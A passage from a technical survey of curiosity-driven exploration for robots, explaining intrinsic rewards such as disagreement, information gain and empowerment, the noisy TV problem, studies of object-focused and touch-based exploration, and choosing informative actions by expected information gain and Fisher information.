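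K is the number of models, μₖ is what model k predicts for action a in situation s, and μ̄ is the average prediction. Aoyama and colleagues use the same kind of spread to measure epistemic uncertainty. The formula does not contain s′, so a robot can calculate the reward before it acts. Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues published in 2020, uses this to train its policy on sequences predicted by its world model, so the policy learns to seek out actions for which the models' predictions differ. A robot rewarded for prediction error has to encounter a surprising outcome before it can learn to return to it.

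*Information gain* measures how much an experience changes the robot's beliefs:

r = D( p(θ | data, s, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | data) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and θ now stands for the weights of the world model. The slide that changed the probabilities of the three pucks from equal to 5, 95 and almost 0 per cent yielded 1.3 bits by this formula. A neural network has far too many weights for this calculation, so VIME, a method from Rein Houthooft and colleagues (2016), approximates the belief about each weight with a bell curve. MaxInfoRL, from Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues, uses ensemble disagreement as an easier-to-compute substitute.

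*Learning progress* is the fall in the average error e on one activity:

r = e(earlier) − e(now)

The robot's reward is the drop in its prediction error. If its error for the box falls from 8 to 3 cm over twenty pushes, the reward is 5. The robot gets no reward for the puck, where the error stays at 1 cm, or for the cloth, where it stays at 5 cm. It therefore keeps pushing the box until its predictions for the box stop improving.

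*Empowerment* values control over the surroundings. It is the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about what happens next:

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

where I is the mutual information between the action A and the next situation S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. Suppose the robot can push the puck north, south, east or west. In the middle of the table the four pushes lead to four different places, which is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the pushes leave the puck where it is, so only three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to 1.6 bits. If the puck is out of reach, or if the result has nothing to do with the push, empowerment is zero.

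A robot with this reward keeps objects within reach and away from corners. However, the reward gives it no reason to move on from a puck it has fully mastered, because the puck still gives it as much control as before.

### The noisy TV

The difficulty with the cloth is known as the noisy TV problem, after an example that Burda and colleagues used. An agent exploring a virtual maze finds a screen showing random images. If its reward is prediction error, it may stop exploring and stay in front of the screen, because it can never predict the next image.

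Suppose three models learn to predict how far a flick moves the cloth. The average is 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Each model learns the average from its own flicks, so after n flicks its estimate is typically off by 5/√n cm. After 2,500 flicks, the three might predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 cm.

| Flicks per model | Typical prediction error | Typical disagreement | Information from one more flick |
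|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.16 bits |
| 100 | 5.0 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.007 bits |
| 2,500 | 5.0 cm | 0.1 cm | 0.0003 bits |

The prediction error never falls below 5 cm, because that much of it is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness that more data can't remove. Disagreement measures only the epistemic part, which comes from what the model hasn't yet learned, and falls to almost zero.

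The last column assumes that both kinds of uncertainty follow bell curves, in which case the gain is ½ log₂(1 + disagreement²/scatter²). Because the gain also depends on scatter, disagreement and information gain can lead to different choices. If the models also disagreed by 2.5 cm about the box, but the box's real movements scattered by only 1 cm, a robot that chooses by disagreement would rate pushing the box and flicking the cloth equally. By information gain, the push would be worth 1.4 bits and the flick 0.16, because the cloth's movements scatter so much that a single flick reveals little about their average.

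Learning progress and empowerment also resist the noisy TV in principle. Random Network Distillation works with a coin, which has two sides, but much less well with a cloth that can fold in endless ways, because each new arrangement is unfamiliar. The features in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module can filter out a cloth moving in a draught, but they do not filter out randomness that the robot causes.

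All of these defences rely on estimates that can be wrong. With only three models, the measured disagreement can easily be off by half. A more serious failure occurs when all the models agree on something false. If they have learned only from rigid objects, they may all predict that a paper cup will keep its shape when the gripper closes, so a robot that looks for disagreement has no reason to squeeze it. The models can also keep disagreeing about what is mostly noise. Three models quickly settle on a single average distance, but they need far more data to predict a whole camera image of a crumpled cloth, and they keep disagreeing until they have it.

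Calculating information gain accurately requires a good estimate of the scatter. If the robot estimates the cloth's scatter at 1 cm when it is really 5 cm, it will value the 101st flick at 0.16 bits, more than twenty times its real value. Learning progress has to be estimated from noisy averages. For the cloth, the average errors over two runs of twenty flicks will typically differ by about 1 cm by chance, and half the time that difference will look like progress. The programmer also has to decide which actions count as the same activity.

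Empowerment is the hardest to calculate, since it requires knowing the likely results of every action in every situation. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in simulation. They suspect that this difficulty is why rewards based on control do badly with camera images. The usual approximations of mutual information seem to scale poorly to such large inputs.

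Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not make a robot curious about objects. As Iten and colleagues point out, a robot can be uncertain about wild movements of its arm through empty air. Practice would reduce this uncertainty but teach the robot nothing about objects.

### Adding curiosity to a task

Most robots have a job to do, so engineers often add curiosity to the task reward as a bonus:

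r̃ = r + λσ(s,a)

Here r is the reward for the task, σ(s,a) is the disagreement about action a in situation s, and λ is the weight given to disagreement. MaxInfoRL adds a further bonus to this sum for varying the actions at random. Random variation alone explores poorly because it doesn't depend on what the robot already knows.

The bonus matters most when the task reward is rare. A robot that earns a point only when the puck enters the goal will at first earn nothing, so it cannot tell a promising push from a useless one. The bonus rewards it for hitting the puck in ways it has not tried. As the models' predictions converge, σ shrinks and the robot learns mainly from the task reward.

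A bonus for prediction error would not shrink like this. Suppose a goal earns 1 point and ends the trial, λ is 0.02 per centimetre, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent (γ = 0.99). Flicking the cloth then earns 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points per step, and flicking it forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, so the robot does best by never scoring. If the bonus is disagreement instead, then after 2,500 flicks all further flicks together are worth at most 0.2 points, which is less than the value of a goal scored at any time in the next hundred steps.

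A badly chosen λ can still spoil the result. If it is too small, the robot may never find the goal, and if it is too large, the robot goes on playing long after it could have scored. Sukhija and colleagues therefore adjust λ automatically during training. Iten and colleagues also divide the disagreement by sense:

λ(ω_v‖σ_v‖ + ω_t‖σ_t‖ + ω_z‖σ_z‖)

The three parts are the disagreement about what the robot will see, what it will touch, and an internal summary of its state. Setting ω_v and ω_z to zero leaves only the touch part, and setting r to zero as well removes the robot's task.

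### Children, adults and agents in the same game

People explore without a programmed reward, which raises the question of whether any of these formulas describes what they do. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) put people and artificial agents into Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The player walks around a grid, finds food and water, fights monsters and makes tools. Some discoveries depend on others. For example, the player needs wood to build a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

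The 26 children, aged 8 to 12, and 24 adults learned what the buttons did but were given no goal and saw no score. They could play for up to 20 minutes. The researchers counted how many of the game's achievements, such as making the pickaxe, each player reached.

The agents each trained for a million steps, about 370 times as many actions as the average adult took and 770 times as many as the average child. One group, called NovelD, was rewarded for moving from familiar into unfamiliar situations, with Random Network Distillation as the measure of familiarity. Another, APT, was rewarded for *entropy*, which here means spreading its time over as many different situations as possible. A control group was rewarded for the achievements themselves, and a fourth group acted at random.

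Adults scored higher than both groups of curious agents on every measure of exploration. The NovelD agents roughly matched the children, except that they saw less of the map. The APT agents did worse than the NovelD agents on nearly every measure, and the random agents came last on almost all of them. Intrinsic rewards therefore helped, but the agents needed far more experience than the children to get as far. Part of the human advantage comes from already knowing what an axe and a tree are for. The researchers tried to narrow this gap by giving the agents labels for the contents of each square instead of raw pixels.

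They then calculated three quantities for every player. Entropy is

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time spent in situation s. For information gain they used a count: trying an action N times in the same situation yields log(1 + N) in total, so in bits the first attempt is worth 1 and the tenth 0.14. Empowerment followed the formula above, with probabilities taken from what the player had actually experienced.

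Adults who reached more achievements scored higher on entropy, empowerment and information gain. Among children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not clearly for information gain. A likely reason is that the count used for information gain rewards any untried action, including the many that have no effect, and Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children have a poorer sense of which actions will work. The information gain result for adults may be fragile. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with the same numbers of participants, reported no significant link between information gain and achievements in either age group.

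The other correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because the measures overlap. The researchers defined a situation partly by what the player was carrying, so making a pickaxe puts the player in a new situation by definition. This tends to raise entropy along with the achievement score. They also summed empowerment over all situations, so a player who reaches more of them has more chances to accumulate it. The study shows that good explorers end up with high entropy and empowerment, but not that they were seeking either.

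Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment climbed steadily throughout. Because of this difference, Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety might guide an agent early on and control might guide it later. They did not test this idea, and they did not train any agents on empowerment, which would have taken too much computation.

They also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those whose remarks more often named a goal ("I need to mine some stuff") reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. None of the three measures includes goals. But the sample is small, and eager players may both achieve more and talk more about their plans.

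Keller and colleagues used a faster version of the same game to test the rewards. Their agents explored for five million steps on intrinsic reward alone, then had to earn achievements using the world model they had built, without further practice in the game. Rewards based on prediction did best, and plain prediction error was among the strongest, even though it can reward agents for seeking out noise. Many rewards based on entropy or control were no better than random exploration. The best agent reached 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the achievements from the start.

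This is consistent with the human results. A person can gain control over a game without calculating mutual information, but an agent has to estimate it from images, and a poor estimate makes a poor reward. The success of plain prediction error also suggests that the noisy TV is a problem only in some environments. It does the most harm where an agent can easily produce endless randomness, as the robot can by flicking its cloth.

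### What a grid leaves out

Crafter is well suited to studying long chains of discovery. It records every action and gives children and agents the same controls, which no laboratory could do with a real playroom. Researchers can use it to show that an agent gets the pickaxe with one reward but not with another.

Crafter has little bearing on learning by touch, because nothing in the game has a weight, slipperiness or softness that the player has to feel. The player uses one button to eat, drink, chop, mine and fight, and most actions have their full effect within one step. A robot, by contrast, has to close its fingers around a milk carton, grip hard enough and lift before it learns anything about the carton's weight.

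Contact is also much easier to find in the game, because the program treats facing a tree and not facing one as different situations. Iten and colleagues note that a real gripper hovering a centimetre above an object is in almost the same position as one pressing on it, although the physics is completely different. A reward that spreads the robot's time evenly over positions would keep its gripper in the air almost all the time.

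Mistakes in the game also do little lasting harm. A player who dies starts again in a new world with an empty inventory, and in Crafter the adults and children did so between 5 and 28 times in a session. A robot that explores a glass jar by dropping it can't try again, because the jar breaks.

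## Does curiosity lead robots to objects, and what do they learn there?

Most movements a robot arm can make don't touch anything. Suppose the arm works in a space 60 cm wide, 60 cm deep and 40 cm high, with one 5 cm cube on the table. If its fingertip goes to random points in that space, only about one in 900 will be within a centimetre of the cube. So a robot that moves at random learns almost nothing about the cube, though it learns a good deal about its own arm.

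A curiosity reward does not necessarily lead a robot to objects, because the robot can also earn it by making unfamiliar movements through empty air. Cameras can worsen this problem, since an arm passing close to the lens changes most of the image, while a cube sliding across the table changes a few pixels. Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *FOCUS*, warn that curious robots may therefore try out poses in front of the camera and ignore the objects. *PlayPolicy* (2026) similarly argues that curiosity rewards in general do not steer a robot hand towards safe contact with objects, and its method learns from human play instead.

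Researchers have four ways to check whether curiosity has helped a robot. They can count how often it touches or moves an object, test how well it predicts what will happen next, record its success at a task, or compare its estimate of a physical property, such as mass, with the true value. A robot that does well on one measure may do poorly on another. For example, it may move a milk carton many times without learning whether the carton is full.

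### From random pokes to curious play

In 2016 Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues had a Baxter robot poke objects on a table at random. The robot learned which poke would turn one camera image into another, and could then plan pokes to move an object to a chosen position. In *The Curious Robot*, from the same year, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues used pushes, pokes and grasps to train a robot's vision.

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* that robots in this period mostly gathered data through random actions. They replaced the random actions with curiosity, in a simulated room 10 metres square that held one or two objects. Their agent was a sphere with a camera and no arm. It could roll around and push or twist any object in view and within 2 metres.

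The agent had two networks. The first, the world model, estimated which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it. The second predicted how large the world model's error would be for each possible next action, and the agent favoured actions with a large predicted error. At first the agent mostly rolled about, and the error fell as the world model learned the effects of rolling. The error rose again because the agent had started to approach objects, which are harder to predict. When the room held two objects and the agent looked 40 steps ahead, it gathered them and played with both at once.

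The curious agent had an object in view and within reach in 61 per cent of frames, compared with 0.4 per cent for an agent that acted at random. These figures include frames in which the agent could have pushed an object but didn't. The curious agent's share was only 13 per cent when its world model predicted the features of the next image instead of the action.

Curiosity improved prediction much less than it increased time spent near objects. With an object in reach, the curious agent's world model identified the applied force correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the random agent's. For twisting forces, the figures were 43 and 41 per cent. Some forces are impossible to identify from images. For example, an object pressed straight down into the floor stays still however hard the agent presses. The prediction error never falls, so an agent rewarded for error can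 keep pressing.

Haber and colleagues tested what else the world model had learned by freezing it and fitting a simple formula that used its internal activity to tell 16 shapes apart. The formula was right 28.5 per cent of the time for the curious agent and 12.3 per cent for the random one, compared with 6 per cent for guessing.

### Putting objects into the reward

Ferraro and colleagues wrote objects into the reward itself. Their world model, FOCUS, keeps a separate list of numbers for each object, and the robot earns a reward when an object's list differs from the others it has produced:

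r ∝ Σ log ‖s − sᵢ‖

Here s is the current list for one object, and sᵢ is one of the K lists most similar to it. The sum runs over those K lists and over all the objects. Waving the arm in the air leaves the cube's list almost unchanged, so the robot can earn the cube's share of the reward only by moving the cube or seeing it in a new way.

FOCUS was compared in simulation with two general curiosity rewards, disagreement (Plan2Explore) and variety (APT), and each had two million steps of free exploration. The table shows how far the objects travelled in an average episode.

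| Objects | FOCUS | Plan2Explore | APT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small cube | 0.15 m | 0.00 m | 0.01 m |
| Two small cubes | 0.40 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m |
| Banana | 0.38 m | 0.11 m | 0.04 m |
| Can | 0.49 m | 0.29 m | 0.14 m |

Robots using the general rewards barely moved the cubes but did better with the larger objects. Plan2Explore turned the handle of a fixed tap as far as FOCUS did, perhaps because a tap cannot roll out of reach.

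Moving objects more did not always bring the robot closer to a useful skill. With two cubes, FOCUS moved them 13 times as far as APT did but never found the reward for lifting, which APT found twice on average. On most of the other tasks FOCUS found the rewards most often, and Ferraro and colleagues report that it was the only method to make significant progress on all the tasks they then trained. During training, however, the simulator gave FOCUS the exact outline of every object, which a real robot would not have.

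Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) also used a world model that represents each object separately, and had the robot plan several steps ahead towards outcomes for which the model's predictions were uncertain. The robot began to handle objects early in its free play. Afterwards it could stack, flip, place and throw them by planning with the same model, without further training, even with a different number of objects.

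Another option is to limit the robot to movements that bring its hand to the object. In *Exploration with Intrinsic Motivation using Object-Action-Outcome Latent Space* (2020), Sener, Nagai and colleagues gave a simulated arm a single type of movement, a curved reach that ends with the fingers closing. The robot could vary the curve, the direction of approach and the hand, and it practised on cups, cylinders and spheres. Software sorted its experiences into five groups by object, action and outcome together. The robot then mostly practised in the group where its predictions were improving fastest, much as the Sony robot dog had done. It was quicker at learning to predict how objects would move and turn than versions that sorted by object, action or outcome alone. But the programmers had chosen a movement that already reached the object, so the experiment shows only that curiosity can help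 a robot choose what to practise once it gets there.

### Curiosity about touch

A robot with touch sensors can find objects without being given their outlines. Iten and colleagues published a method for this, called TACEX, in September 2026. The fingers of their simulated gripper carry a grid of sensing cells that each record pressure and sideways forces. In the air every cell reads zero, so the models soon learn to predict zero and their predictions agree. On contact the readings depend on where the fingers land and whether the object slips, and the predictions differ again. Differences between the models' touch predictions are therefore concentrated around objects.

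The policy adds the bonus for disagreement, weighted by sense, to the task reward it expects, and favours actions with a high total:

π(a|s) ∝ exp( [Q(s,a) + λD(s,a)] / α )

Q is the expected task reward, D is the weighted disagreement, and α sets how much randomness remains in the robot's choice. Suppose λ and α are both 1, and two actions have the same Q. Waving the arm produces a disagreement of 3 about vision and 0 about touch. Closing the gripper on a cube produces 1 about vision and 3 about touch.

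| Senses in the reward | Waving | Gripping | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 3 | 1 | Waving is 7 times as likely |
| Touch only | 0 | 3 | Gripping is 20 times as likely |
| Vision and touch | 3 | 4 | Gripping is 3 times as likely |

In their first experiments, Iten and colleagues used no task reward and compared different weights over five runs each. The versions with touch in the reward grasped far more often than the versions without touch. They also handled the object more than an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that was training to carry it to a target and received no reward until the object was near the target.

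To test whether this grasping was useful, Iten and colleagues stopped the exploration and calculated the reward each recorded moment would have earned in the pick-and-place task. A new policy then learned the task from these recordings alone. The recordings from touch-driven exploration led to good policies, some of which may have outperformed the agent that had practised the task directly.

With four objects on the table, a robot driven by curiosity about touch alone spent nearly all its grasps on one of them. Iten and colleagues measured how evenly the robot spread its grasps using the *effective number* of objects, 2^H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the shares of grasps that went to each object. This number is 4 if all four objects get equal shares and 1 if one object gets every grasp. It was about 1 with curiosity about touch alone and about 2 with curiosity about touch and vision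 together. A value of 2 could come from two objects sharing the grasps equally, or from one object taking 80 per cent of them and the others 10, 5 and 5. Touch alone gave slightly better results on the pick-and-place task, which needs only one object, but a robot that has to learn about everything on the table would be better off with both senses.

In the second set of experiments, the robot already had skills from π₀, a vision-language-action model. This large network, trained on robot demonstrations, turns camera images and a written command into movements. It produces each movement by gradually refining random noise, so different noise leads to a different movement. Iten and colleagues left π₀ unchanged and trained a small policy to choose the noise. This policy received the touch readings, and its reward combined task success with the curiosity bonus.

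The researchers tested TACEX on eight simulated household tasks from the LIBERO-90 collection, including putting a bottle of ketchup in a tray, and ran each task ten times. TACEX did better than a version with neither touch nor curiosity on several tasks, but not all. Where π₀ already explored enough by itself, the curiosity bonus made little difference and sometimes hurt performance.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the robot with TACEX both feels the object and is curious about what it feels. Iten and colleagues tested these separately on the ketchup task. Touch readings helped even without curiosity, and the robot did best when it also had a curiosity reward that included touch. It did worse when it could feel the ketchup but was curious only about its other senses.

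On each of five of the tasks, curiosity about touch and vision together had the highest average success at the end of training. It also beat versions that added up the readings from all the cells into one total force, so where the pressure falls on the finger seems to matter. But on several tasks, curiosity that ignored touch came close. The case for touch is therefore stronger for a robot learning from scratch than for one that already knows how to reach for things.

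All of these tests were simulated, with one type of gripper and no fragile or soft objects. Iten and colleagues did not add noise or wear to the sensors. On a real gripper, a drifting sensor could make the models disagree even in empty air, and the reward would then no longer draw the robot to objects. The reward also does not limit how hard the robot presses.

A hand with several fingers may need a different reward. According to *ContactExplorer* (2026), novelty in force is an unreliable signal because forces change abruptly when fingers make and break contact. Novelty in the distance between hand and object is a smoother signal, but a hand can earn that reward by hovering near the object. *ContactExplorer* instead rewards new combinations of finger and object region, such as the thumb on a rim it has not touched before.

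### Learning to see by moving

Curiosity can also help a robot learn to see. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand and a fixed camera. A network compressed each camera image into a short code, then rebuilt the image from that code. *Visual curiosity* rewards the robot for reaching views that the network rebuilds badly. Their method, DySCOVER, adds a second reward for movements whose results a world model predicts badly.

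Used directly, the second reward has an unwanted side effect. Big movements change the image a lot and so tend to produce big errors, which encourages the arm to flail. DySCOVER therefore has another small network that learns how large the error usually is for a given situation and action. The robot earns a reward only when the actual error e is larger than this baseline b:

r = max(0, log e − log b)

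If a wide swing usually gives an error of 8 and does so again, the reward is zero. A small nudge that usually gives an error of 1 but this time gives 3 earns a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. Without the baseline, the swing would have earned more than the nudge.

The baseline also makes the fluttering cloth less attractive, because the network learns that the error there is always high. The robot can still gain a little reward from the cloth's randomness, because it is rewarded when a flick gives an error above the usual level but not penalized when the error is below it.

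After ten million simulated steps, Zarifis and colleagues tested how well each version could rebuild 3,000 new images.

| Exploration | Error compared with visual curiosity alone |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 25.9% higher |
| Prediction error only | 3.7% lower |
| Both, without the baseline | 6.8% lower |
| Both, with the baseline (DySCOVER) | 14.5% lower |

Across three runs, the error typically varied by 2 per cent for visual curiosity and 4 per cent for DySCOVER. The 14.5 per cent improvement is much larger than this variation, but the 3.7 per cent improvement could be due to chance.

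This experiment had no objects and only the robot moved, so the result shows that curiosity helped it learn what its own arm and hand look like. Zarifis and colleagues left objects out on purpose, so that the robot would first learn the effects of its own movements. They then added objects and continued for another million steps. DySCOVER shifted an object by more than 5 cm about 5.5 times in every 4,000 steps, compared with 4.6 times for visual curiosity, so pushes this large were rare with both methods. DySCOVER's error on the parts of the image showing objects was 17 per cent lower than that of visual curiosity.

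Part of the improvement came from DySCOVER starting in the new scene with a better vision network. When visual curiosity started with the same network, its error was 5 per cent above DySCOVER's, instead of about 11 per cent. So roughly half of the gap was due to what the robot did after the objects appeared.

*Push, See, Predict* (2025) is an earlier method from a team that included two of the same researchers. As Zarifis and colleagues describe it, software first divides each image into a fixed number of objects, a world model predicts how they will move, and the robot uses prediction error to choose among ready-made pushes. This also improved the robot's ability to rebuild images, mainly compared with random or hand-written ways of choosing. The ready-made pushes bring the robot into contact with objects, as the curved reach does for Sener's robot. DySCOVER doesn't need software to pick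 out the objects, but it has no built-in movement for making contact and has to discover pushing by itself.

### Which rewards build useful models?

None of these experiments compares more than a handful of rewards. Keller and colleagues tested 24, both in the Crafter game and on a simulated arm in a kitchen. The arm explored for a million steps and then had to perform tasks that its policies had practised only inside the world model.

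Success varied sharply between objects. Random Network Distillation, which rewards unfamiliar situations, led to success on the microwave task in every trial. None of the 24 rewards led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL, a variety reward, worked on the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of trials. Keller and colleagues caution against ranking the rewards on these results, but the results do show that a robot exploring a kitchen can master one object and learn nothing usable about another nearby.

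They also tested whether more complicated rewards are worth using, in Crafter and with a simulated walking figure. The numbers below are the average improvement over learning the task from scratch with the same amount of task practice, as a percentage of a fully trained agent's score.

| Simple reward | Gain | More elaborate relative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | 17.7% | Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 12.8% |
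| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% | Two finer estimates of information gain | 18.0% and 10.7% |
| Random Network Distillation | 20.1% | Never Give Up | 23.8% |

Only the last addition helped. Never Give Up multiplies novelty over the agent's whole life by novelty within the current episode, which also discourages the agent from repeating what it has just done. The choice of features can matter more than the type of reward. Proto-RL and APT both reward variety, but Proto-RL gained 25.8 per cent and APT lost 1.7 per cent. Neither the game nor the walking figure involves handling objects, so it is uncertain whether the same pattern holds for a gripper.

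Such comparisons can leave out the time spent exploring. In Crafter, an agent that had first explored for five million steps with Never Give Up scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice on the task. An agent without exploration took about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score, so for a single task it would have been quicker to practise the task from the start. Exploring first is worthwhile only if the same exploration serves several tasks, or if task practice takes far more resources than free play.

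### Handling an object without knowing its weight

Apart from the early poking studies, the experiments measured the following.

| Study | Contact with objects | Prediction or vision | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haber and colleagues | Time within reach | Forces, location, shape | – |
| Ferraro and colleagues | Contact, distance moved | – | Lifting, pushing, turning |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | Interaction during free play | – | Stacking, flipping, placing, throwing |
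| Sener and colleagues | – | How objects move and turn | – |
| Iten and colleagues | Time spent grasping | – | Pick-and-place, household tasks |
| Zarifis and colleagues | Objects moved | Rebuilding images | – |
| Keller and colleagues | – | – | Walking, kitchen tasks, Crafter |

The table has no column for physical properties because none of these studies compared what the robot had learned with an object's true mass, friction or stiffness. Task success is a poor substitute for that comparison. A gripper that squeezes hard can lift a cube of 50 grams or 500 without distinguishing between them, and a pick-and-place score would not reveal this.

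Accurate prediction is a better sign, but a world model trained only on slow, steady pushes of a puck can predict the next push perfectly even if its estimate of the puck's mass is wrong. Curiosity might correct this by itself. If the models' predictions differ on how much the puck will load the arm when lifted, a reward for disagreement encourages the robot to lift it. This works only if the models predict that load and not just camera images.

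The method that Haber and colleagues used for shapes could test this directly. A researcher would let the robot explore, freeze its world model and fit a simple formula that estimates mass from the model's internal activity after the robot has handled an object. The estimates would be easy to check because simulators already store the true masses. The objects would have to look identical and differ only in weight, like the two milk cartons, because otherwise the formula could estimate mass from appearance alone rather than from what the robot had learned by touch.

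## How does a robot choose the most informative action?

A curious robot may lift a puck because its models predict different loads, even if no one has asked for the puck's mass. If someone does ask, the robot can compare the available tests in advance and run the one it expects to be most informative. Roboticists mainly compare tests by expected information gain, which measures how much uncertainty a test should remove, and Fisher information, which measures how strongly the result depends on the property being tested.

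### Expected information gain

Suppose a robot has to find out whether a painted cup is metal or plastic, and both are equally likely. It can tap the cup and listen, which identifies the material correctly 90 per cent of the time, or squeeze it, which works 60 per cent of the time.

The robot's uncertainty is the entropy of its beliefs, which for two equally likely materials is 1 bit. If the tap indicates metal, the probability of metal rises to 90 per cent and the entropy falls to

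−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

A tap that indicates plastic leaves the same amount. The *expected information gain* of an action is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG(a) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | result of a) ]

Here θ is the unknown property, and E averages over the possible results of action a, weighting each by the probability the robot assigns to it. On average, a tap reduces uncertainty by 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A squeeze leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of only 0.03, so the robot taps.

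After a first tap that indicates metal, a second tap gives 0.21 bits of information on average, provided its errors are independent of the first tap's. The robot expects the second tap to agree with the first 82 per cent of the time, which would make it 99 per cent sure of metal. Otherwise the taps conflict and the robot returns to even odds, less certain than it was after the first tap. A single result can therefore increase uncertainty, but the average over all possible results never does if the robot has the right error rates. If thick paint deadens the sound in the same way every time, the errors are not independent and a second tap gives no information.

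### A robot that looks, weighs and squeezes

*Interactive Learning of Physical Object Properties Through Robot Manipulation* (Kruzliak, Hartvich and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that chooses among five actions by expected information gain. It can use a camera to guess an object's category (such as mug or wine glass), use a camera to guess its material, poke it and classify the sound, lift it to weigh it, or squeeze it.

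The robot keeps its beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked properties in which the probabilities of one depend on another. Its properties are category, material, elasticity, density and volume. The researchers took typical volumes from an online shop and typical densities and elasticities from technical literature. If the camera identifies a wine glass, the material is more likely to be glass, which changes the expected density and elasticity. An action can therefore provide information about properties it doesn't measure.

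To predict what an action will reveal, the robot also needs to know how reliable the action is. The researchers measured this in advance.

| Action | Property | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Look | Category (10 options) | Right 63% of the time |
| Look | Material (8 options) | Right 24% of the time |
| Poke and listen | Material (8 options) | Right 10% of the time |
| Weigh | Density | Typically off by 223 kg/m³ |
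| Squeeze | Elasticity | Typically off by 10 kPa |

Random guessing among eight materials would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, so listening to a poke was far less useful than the tap in the example. When the researchers asked for the material, the robot always weighed the object first, although two other actions measure material directly. It did so because the reference densities range from 92 kg/m³ for foam to 7,900 kg/m³ for metal. An error of 223 kg/m³ hardly matters for telling foam from metal, but it matters more for telling soft plastic (1,300 kg/m³) from hard plastic (1,500 kg/m³).

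The 17 test objects included some whose looks mislead: a real and a plastic banana, wine glasses made of glass and of plastic, and a soft and a hardened sponge that looked identical. When asked about a sponge's stiffness, the robot first judged its category by sight and then squeezed it. The robot got the same answer for both sponges by sight, and could tell which one was hard after squeezing them.

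The robot stops when no remaining action has a positive expected information gain. When it had to learn an object's category, it stopped after one look in about half the runs, but when it had to learn stiffness, it typically used all five actions.

Expected information gain is never negative when calculated exactly, so a robot following this rule would rarely stop. It stops here because Kruzliak and colleagues use an approximation. For category and material, they calculate the uncertainty left after a measurement from the action's error rates alone, ignoring what the robot already knows. The second tap on the painted cup would then have an expected gain of 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits instead of 0.21, and the robot would not make it. This approximation is quick to calculate, but it can end the tests when several mediocre measurements together would have settled the question. But the researchers also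 found that extra measurements sometimes added noise, so stopping early has benefits too.

The researchers compared the robot with one that chose its actions at random. With the stopping rule switched off, both robots performed all five actions, so any advantage had to come from the order. Choosing by information gain sharply reduced uncertainty about the object's category after the first action, and on average brought the robot's beliefs closer to the truth. But random choice is easy to beat, and when the robot had to learn the category it always began with the camera, so a fixed rule of looking first would have made the same first choice.

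The group also published a database of more than 24,000 measurements of 63 objects, made with four grippers. It contains images, squeeze curves, joint torques and poke sounds. Other researchers can use such data to work out error rates for their own robots, but the measurements depend heavily on the hardware. The gripper in these experiments could not measure elasticity above 95 kPa, which is below the reference values for wood, glass, ceramic and metal. Kruzliak and colleagues describe generalising across devices as a fundamental challenge.

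### Fisher information and the sliding puck

A robot can easily compare five actions one by one, but a push can vary continuously in speed, direction and point of contact, so the robot needs a model to predict how informative each possible movement would be. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), for example, a robot handing over an object uses a model of its gripper's motion to predict how much each candidate movement would reduce its uncertainty about the contact. It picks the movement with the highest information gain after adding a regularization term, a standard way to discourage extreme solutions.

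*Fisher information* measures how sensitive the data are to a small change in the property:

I(θ) = E[ (∂ log p(data | θ) / ∂θ)² ]

If the measurement is a predictable value f(θ) plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, this simplifies to

I(θ) = (∂f/∂θ)² / σ²

Fisher information also limits how accurate an estimate can be. According to the *Cramér–Rao bound*, no estimate that is right on average can have a variance below 1/I(θ).

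Suppose the robot wants the friction coefficient μ of the puck and measures how far the puck slides after release at speed v. The stopping distance is d = v²/(2μg), so

∂d/∂μ = −v²/(2μ²g)

I(μ) = v⁴/(4μ⁴g²σ²)

With fixed measurement noise, the information grows as the fourth power of the speed. The table shows this for a 0.6 kg puck with a friction coefficient of 0.10 and a distance measurement that is typically off by 10 cm.

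| Release speed | Stopping distance | Kinetic energy | Relative information | Smallest typical error in μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.075 J | 1 | 0.078 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.51 m | 0.30 J | 16 | 0.020 |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.04 m | 1.2 J | 256 | 0.005 |

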